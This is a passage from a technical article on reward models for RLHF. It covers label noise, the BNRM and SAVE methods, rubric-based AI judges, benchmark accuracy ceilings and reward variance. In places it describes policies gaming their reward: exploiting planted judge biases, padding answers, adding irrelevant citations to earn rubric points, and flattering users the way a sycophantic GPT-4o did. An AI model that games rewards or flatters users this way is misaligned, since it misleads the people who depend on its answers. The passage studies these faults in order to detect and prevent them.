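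BNRM's lead is even smaller against GRM, a stronger baseline that is still trained to generate text while it learns to score. With 40,000 training pairs and flipped labels, GRM reached 71.1% on Unified-Feedback, within a point of BNRM. With 400,000 noisy pairs, GRM was slightly ahead, at 75.3% against 74.4%. However, BNRM added only 8% to the training time of the 2-billion-parameter model and just over 1% for an 8-billion-parameter one, whereas an ensemble multiplies the compute needed by the number of members.

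On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 with the ordinary model to 0.12 with BNRM. Despite this weaker length bias, accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so BNRM still scored the worse answer higher in most of them.

Results for trained policies are also mixed. BNRM's developers report that PPO with an 8-billion-parameter BNRM improved two starting policies by an average of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight benchmarks. However, averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain came from a single trivia test.

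### Learning from the policy's own outputs

All the designs described so far keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes. Retraining it on new comparisons might help, but human labels are expensive. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that updates the reward model during RL without new labels.

SAVE adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. At each step:

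1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. SAVE treats responses well above the predicted average as good and those well below it as bad. It ignores the ones near the average, with a threshold that loosens during training.
3. The reward model learns to score the good group above the average and the bad group below it.
4. The policy trains on the updated scores.

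The starting point was a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The table shows its accuracy after updates on responses from Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model | Average of six benchmarks | Human choices (PPE-P) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4% | 68.5% |
| Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.1% | 68.3% |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.5% | 67.8% |
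| SAVE | 77.3% | 68.6% |

SAVE did better than extra training on old data, and letting the policy change added 0.8 points. Simply pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses barely helped. The paper attributes this to pairs of equally good answers, which the reward model learns to separate by superficial differences.

Accuracy in predicting human choices rose by only 0.2 points, and with a different policy, Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 68.4% to 67.5% on the same benchmark. New policies trained with the improved reward model did better than those trained with ordinary GRPO. In comparisons decided by an AI judge, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7% to 54.2%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 30.2% to 33.9%.

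SAVE is limited because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it overrates padding, padded responses will score above the average, and SAVE will treat them as good examples and raise their scores further. Training on the policy's current responses can make the reward model more consistent on them, but it cannot reveal whether annotators were wrong or disagreed. The SAVE paper calls for human studies, especially for highly subjective instructions.

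### Rubrics and AI judges

Some developers now avoid a fitted score altogether. In the simplest version, a language model acts as the judge and rates a response or compares two. A rubric makes the judge's task more specific by listing criteria with weights. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

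When people want different answers to the same question, like the two who asked for the South African president's name, one for a quiz and one for an article, the rubric's weights determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for naming Ramaphosa, 1 for brevity and 1 for advice about checking recent sources. The short answer without the advice and the longer one with it both earn 4 points out of 5, or 0.8. If the rubric's author raises the weight of brevity to 2, the short answer earns 0.83 and the longer one 0.67. Raising the weight of the advice to 2 instead reverses these scores.

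With a rubric-based reward, the rubric's author settles disagreements for everyone, instead of leaving them in the labels. GRPO can turn even a slight difference in the rubric's weights into a strong preference. A vague criterion, such as "an appropriate level of detail", leaves the decision to the judge and makes it harder to see. Still, anyone can read a rubric and object to a weight, which is much harder with a network's parameters. A developer that knows who is asking could also keep separate rubrics for different users.

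Rubrics have improved policies on open-ended tasks. *AutoRule* uses a reasoning model to explain annotators' choices and condense the explanations into rules. It then supplements the learned score with the share of rules that a response satisfies. This raised a Llama-3-8B policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by a relative 28.6% over GRPO with the learned score alone.

In the 2025 paper *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues similarly wrote a checklist for each instruction and had AI judges and small programs check responses against it. Of the methods compared, only this one improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results on all five benchmarks. The model gained 4 and 6 points on two tests of following detailed instructions and 3 points on Arena-Hard. The largest gains were therefore on tests whose criteria can be right or wrong,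 while AI judges decided much of the rest.

Judges perform worse when the right answer depends on the person, as the earlier tests of personal preferences showed. A rubric could help here only if it contained that person's criteria.

The BNRM paper compares an AI judge with people on a small scale. GPT-4.1 and two experts compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original Llama model. The experts judged a sample of 50 pairs.

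| Judge | Trained policy better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Expert 1 | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

On average, the human experts confirm the verdict of the AI judge, GPT-4.1, as the developers conclude. But GPT-4.1's results closely match those of the second expert, while the first saw a lead of only 10 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 50. With only the AI judge's results, the developers would not have known that an expert might see little difference.

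### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel of AI judges, like an ensemble of reward models, helps less when its members make the same errors. At an error correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Real models' errors seem to be substantially correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the most accurate judges may therefore make a panel less diverse.

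The problem is more direct when one model is both judge and policy, as in DeepSeek-V4's training on tasks that are hard to check. A weakness that leads the model to write a persuasive but wrong answer may also lead it to accept one. Hong and colleagues note that language models used as annotators tend to favour their own writing. Human annotations can correct some of this bias if the annotators do not share it.

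Specific criteria leave the judge less room for error, but policies still learned to exploit most of the biases that researchers planted in rubric-based judges. A rubric also rewards only what it lists. If it gives a point for citing a source but none for citing one that supports the claim, the policy can earn the point with an irrelevant citation.

The table compares these designs with the corrected losses and distributional reward models from earlier sections. The last column shows whether researchers tested each one on conflicting judgements from several people, because neither flipped labels nor a single combined verdict can substitute for such disagreement.

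| Design | Error it addresses | Main cost | Tested with real human disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected losses | Random labelling errors | An estimate of the error rate; risk of erasing minority views | Rarely; mostly with artificial flips |
| Distributional reward models | Loss of information about disagreement | Several votes or ratings per pair, or extra grades | Yes, but rarely by training a policy |
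| Ensemble with minimum or variance penalty | High scores on which the members differ | Several reward models; some good unusual answers lost | No; random flips of 25% and 35% |
| Worst-case regret | Limited score errors in an unknown direction | A budget to choose and tune | No; one gold reward model |
| Batch average near zero | Unstable scores and reliance on style | Lower accuracy where style is a good guide | No; one verdict per pair |
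| Similar scores for paraphrases | Sensitivity to wording | Paraphrases of the training data | No; one verdict per pair |
| Bayesian non-negative model | Reliance on irrelevant features | 1% to 8% more training time | No; artificial flips, and two experts on 50 pairs |
| SAVE | Training data that the policy has outgrown | Reward-model updates throughout RL | No; benchmarks and AI judges |
| Rubrics and AI judges | Faults that a clear criterion can describe | Criteria to write; a judge's verdict on every response | Rarely; AI judges decide most tests |

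## How can a reward model be tested before it is used?

The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs on which the reward model scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. It takes little compute because it requires no policy training, and most leaderboards use some version of it.

### How high can accuracy go?

If people disagree about which of two answers is better, no ranking can match everyone's label. For example, annotators might split 90/10 on 60% of pairs and 60/40 on the other 40%.

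| Split | Share of pairs | Two annotators agree | Majority's choice matches one annotator's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 60/40 | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 78% |

A reward model that always picks the more popular answer scores 78%, the highest possible score. One that gets every clear pair right but guesses on the close ones scores 74%, so accuracy barely reflects whether a model has learned anything about the pairs that divide people. The maximum score also depends on how the test's makers chose the pairs and labels. Using the majority vote of three annotators as the label would raise it to 84%, and dropping the close pairs would raise it to 90%.

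Higher accuracy can also mean that a reward model has learned the raters' bias. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, 70% of raters prefer a padded answer to a better one. A reward model that prefers the better answers matches 30% of those labels, while one that prefers the padded answers matches 70%. If both match 80% of the other labels, the first scores 70% overall and the second 78%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the biased model. In WorldPM, accuracy on some subjective tests similarly levelled off as the models came to rely less on length.

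When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After training, the model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs in that data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the label both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it matched neither time. Either many of the labels in the second group were mistaken or the two models shared a bias.

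Cleaning a test set with an AI judge doesn't resolve this ambiguity. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair in the same data four times and discarded the pairs on which its judgments were evenly split. Accuracy on the remaining pairs partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

### What do the benchmarks contain?

Most of the main benchmarks test correctness more than subjective preference. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* this way because they considered human preferences a subjective target. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations.

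RewardBench 2 takes its labels from a different source in each domain. Two AI judges must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, while programs check whether answers follow precise instructions. For maths, the team took a majority vote over sampled answers and then checked every example by hand. In the domain closest to open-ended chat, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so they are off-topic for the original.

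A further domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does well if its scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. This tests whether the model arbitrarily favours some right answers over others, but not how it handles differences between people.

The table gives the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the strongest model in a comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026).

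| Benchmark | Basis of the labels | Role of taste | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, AI judges and manual checks | Small | 78.2% |
| RM-Bench | Planted factual errors, code tests, known answers and safety cases | Small | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | Small | 73.4% |
| PPE Correctness | Correctness in maths, science, code and instructions | Small | 75.1% |
| RMB | Human or AI judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness | Moderate | 81.2% |
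| PPE Preference | People's choices | Large | 70.6% |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that code and maths make up 57% of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts. A related model built on Llama scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

Frontier language models acting as judges show the same divide between correctness and taste. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a version of RewardBench 2 with two answers per question. GPT-5-chat scored 93.4% there but 66.6% on PPE Preference. The two-answer version is much easier than the original, because a judge that preferred the right answer to each of three wrong ones 93% of the time, independently, would prefer it to all three only 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two-answer version (92.0% against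 90.1%) but lower on PPE Preference (62.7% against 69.8%). The newer model may be ignoring superficial features that people reward, or it may understand their taste less well. Neither comparison includes the newest frontier models.

If the people whose preferences make up PPE Preference agree with each other about as often as paid annotators do, the highest achievable score would be between 72% and 83%. The best scores, around 70%, may therefore be closer to the limit than they look.

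*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, the hardest test of taste. It contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, screened to remove errors and large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. On average, four ordinary reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, and 14 language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time.

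RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The labels are therefore predictable, and label noise alone doesn't explain the low scores elsewhere. But the paper's abstract attributes the 81.8% to reasoning reward models in general, although the other two scored between 50% and 63%. The paper also reports nearly identical English results in every genre for two unrelated reward models, so one set of results may be a mistake.

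Developers can also choose from a growing number of specialised benchmarks. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists some for instruction following, images, document retrieval and agents, and notes that results depend heavily on the task.

### Does a higher score lead to a better policy?

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it will perform in best-of-n sampling, where it picks the best of several responses. Malik's team used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each question from seven tests other than RewardBench 2, mostly with checkable answers. The average quality of the responses a model chose had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

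The relationship was much weaker for PPO. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and DPO on the same preference data raised that average to 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but PPO did about as well as DPO with any suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Ivison and colleagues had found a similar plateau.

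Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped the policy because they came from a different line of models. Even a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

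Other experiments find that more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies. Liu and colleagues ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy on the cleaned data ranged from 46% to 78%. More accurate models produced policies with higher reward scores on the mixed test set, though the policy trained with the most accurate model came second on helpfulness. In the diffusion study, three reward models with average benchmark scores of 62.3, 64.3 and 66.2 produced policies that scored 71.5, 73.6 and 74.8 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, but three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

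In its larger comparison, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and measured the gains with another reward model. Accuracy predicted these gains poorly, with a rank correlation that was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to affect training. Suppose the policy's responses score 2 on average. If a reward model gives the worse of two answers 1.0 and the better one 0.5, training will normally make both less common, so the wrong order does little harm. If it gives them 3.0 and 2.5, training may make the worse answer more common. Counting only mistakes of the second kind usually improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

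Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the policy they are used to train. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two AI judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily under both. On outside tests, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

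Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, someone has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but praises only its bullet points. A policy could exploit that judge by adding bullet points to a cold reply. On HelpSteer3, the reasons given for correct verdicts failed to match a reference explanation 59% of the time for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B.

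This check is useful, but it depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which generated the reference explanations and checked whether each judge's reasons matched them. For PPE Preference, the reference explanations were guesses about why people chose as they did. The experiment also compares only two judges, and the better one belongs to the same model family as the policy.

For personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores predict best-of-n and PPO results significantly better than other benchmarks do. This fits the general pattern that a test is more informative the more closely it resembles how the reward model will be used.

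### Separating the policy's own responses

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but RL also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. They measure this separation by the reward variance for a prompt x:

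reward variance = average over the policy's responses y of ( r(x, y) − average score )²

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often.

| Response | True quality | Accurate reward model | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.00007 | 0.18 |
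| Average quality after one update | – | 0.503 | 0.635 |

The update multiplies each response's probability by e^(score − average score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Average quality starts at 0.5. The accurate reward model barely changes the policy, while the flawed one improves it quickly even though it ranks the bad response above the middling one.

In general, if all the likely responses score about the same, none beats the average by much, so the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, is close to zero. Razin's team prove that the gradient also can't grow quickly from there. The time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount increases at least in proportion to

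1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

Multiplying all the scores by 50 would solve the problem in the example. It would not help if a reward model already used a wide range of scores for other responses but gave this policy's responses nearly the same score. GRPO should be less affected because it rescales the scores within each group, but the rescaling would also magnify any errors in those small gaps.

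In the main experiment, the team trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also shrank the gaps between the gold reward model's scores without changing the order of the scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
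| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

An artificial version of the gold reward model, with perfect accuracy but tiny gaps between rewards, improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the less accurate models raised the gold reward faster than the gold model itself. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the artificial model was included, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement.

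A reward model's variance mainly affects how fast the policy trains, while its accuracy affects whether the policy moves in the right direction. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's score the most, but not the gold reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy being trained. For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

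Before starting RL, a developer can sample several responses per prompt from the policy and measure the variance and accuracy of the reward model's scores on them. But with subjective feedback, more variance isn't always better. If people are evenly divided between two answers, the correct score gap is zero, and a reward model that scores the answers far apart will train the policy faster towards a preference that half the people don't share.

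### Checks beyond accuracy

Four further checks look for different faults. The stopping rules in the table are reasonable inferences from the experiments, not established standards.

| Check | Detects | Misses | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a stronger judge | Bad responses among the top scorers | Responses that only RL would reach; biases the judge shares | Judged quality falls as n grows |
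| Edits to length or tone alone | Suspected surface biases | Biases nobody thought to test | A worthless edit raises the score as much as a real improvement |
| Calibration on pairs with many votes | Overconfidence about divisive pairs | Biases most voters share | Evenly split pairs get gaps as wide as unanimous ones |
| New human labels during training | Overoptimisation on the policy's current outputs | Biases the raters share; slow or rare harms | The score rises while people prefer an earlier version |

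For best-of-n, a single batch of, say, 256 responses per prompt is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. Wang's team tested reward models this way on checkable questions, with up to 32 answers per question. With some reward models, the selected answers stopped improving or got worse as n grew. A reward model that passes this test may still fail under PPO. The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and have different training data, to reduce the risk of shared errors.

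For the editing test, a developer might add a paragraph of padding, or make the tone warmer without changing the facts. When Revel and colleagues rewrote texts to sound more positive, their reward model disagreed with the human labels more often. They also had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in each text and estimated how much each added to the score. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, and eloquence added 0.81. This second method can reveal biases nobody suspected, but features often occur together, so an edit gives clearer evidence of cause.

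People should also compare the edited versions, because a higher score for the warmer tone is correct if users prefer it. Changing only the user's stated opinion tests for flattery in the same way.

Calibration means that predicted preferences match actual votes. On pairs with a score gap of 2, for example, about 88% of votes should go to the higher-scoring answer. Ten votes on one pair leave a margin of error of up to about 30 percentage points, but pooling a hundred similar pairs reduces it to a few points. Developers should also check divisive pairs separately, because overconfidence on these can cancel out underconfidence on others.

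The diffusion study tests the spread of a reward model's scores in a similar way. Its model turns random noise into a score through a series of small corrections, and repeating this 32 times gives a distribution. The distribution had separate peaks for 63% of responses that people had rated both high and low for helpfulness, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by no more than one point, so separate peaks are an unreliable sign of disagreement.

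The spread was more useful for finding decisions likely to be wrong. Accuracy was 80.8% on all RMB helpfulness pairs and 88.1% after dropping the 30% on which the model was least certain. Penalising uncertain responses in best-of-n selection improved results by less than half a percentage point.

Once RL begins, the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving. It rose in both of Lai's runs, including the one that collapsed. People should therefore regularly compare the current policy's answers with an earlier version's, without knowing which is which. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent comparisons and 5 with 400, so small declines are easy to miss. Between these rounds, a developer can track the score of a second reward model trained on separate preference pairs, as in the Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*.

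The raters need enough time to check facts, and some should come from outside the group that supplied the training labels. Otherwise they may reward the same faults that the reward model does, much as the user trial of GPT-4o gave a favourable result for a sycophantic model. Several people should judge each pair, because a 50% win rate could mean that nobody notices a difference, or that half the users are happier and half are less happy.
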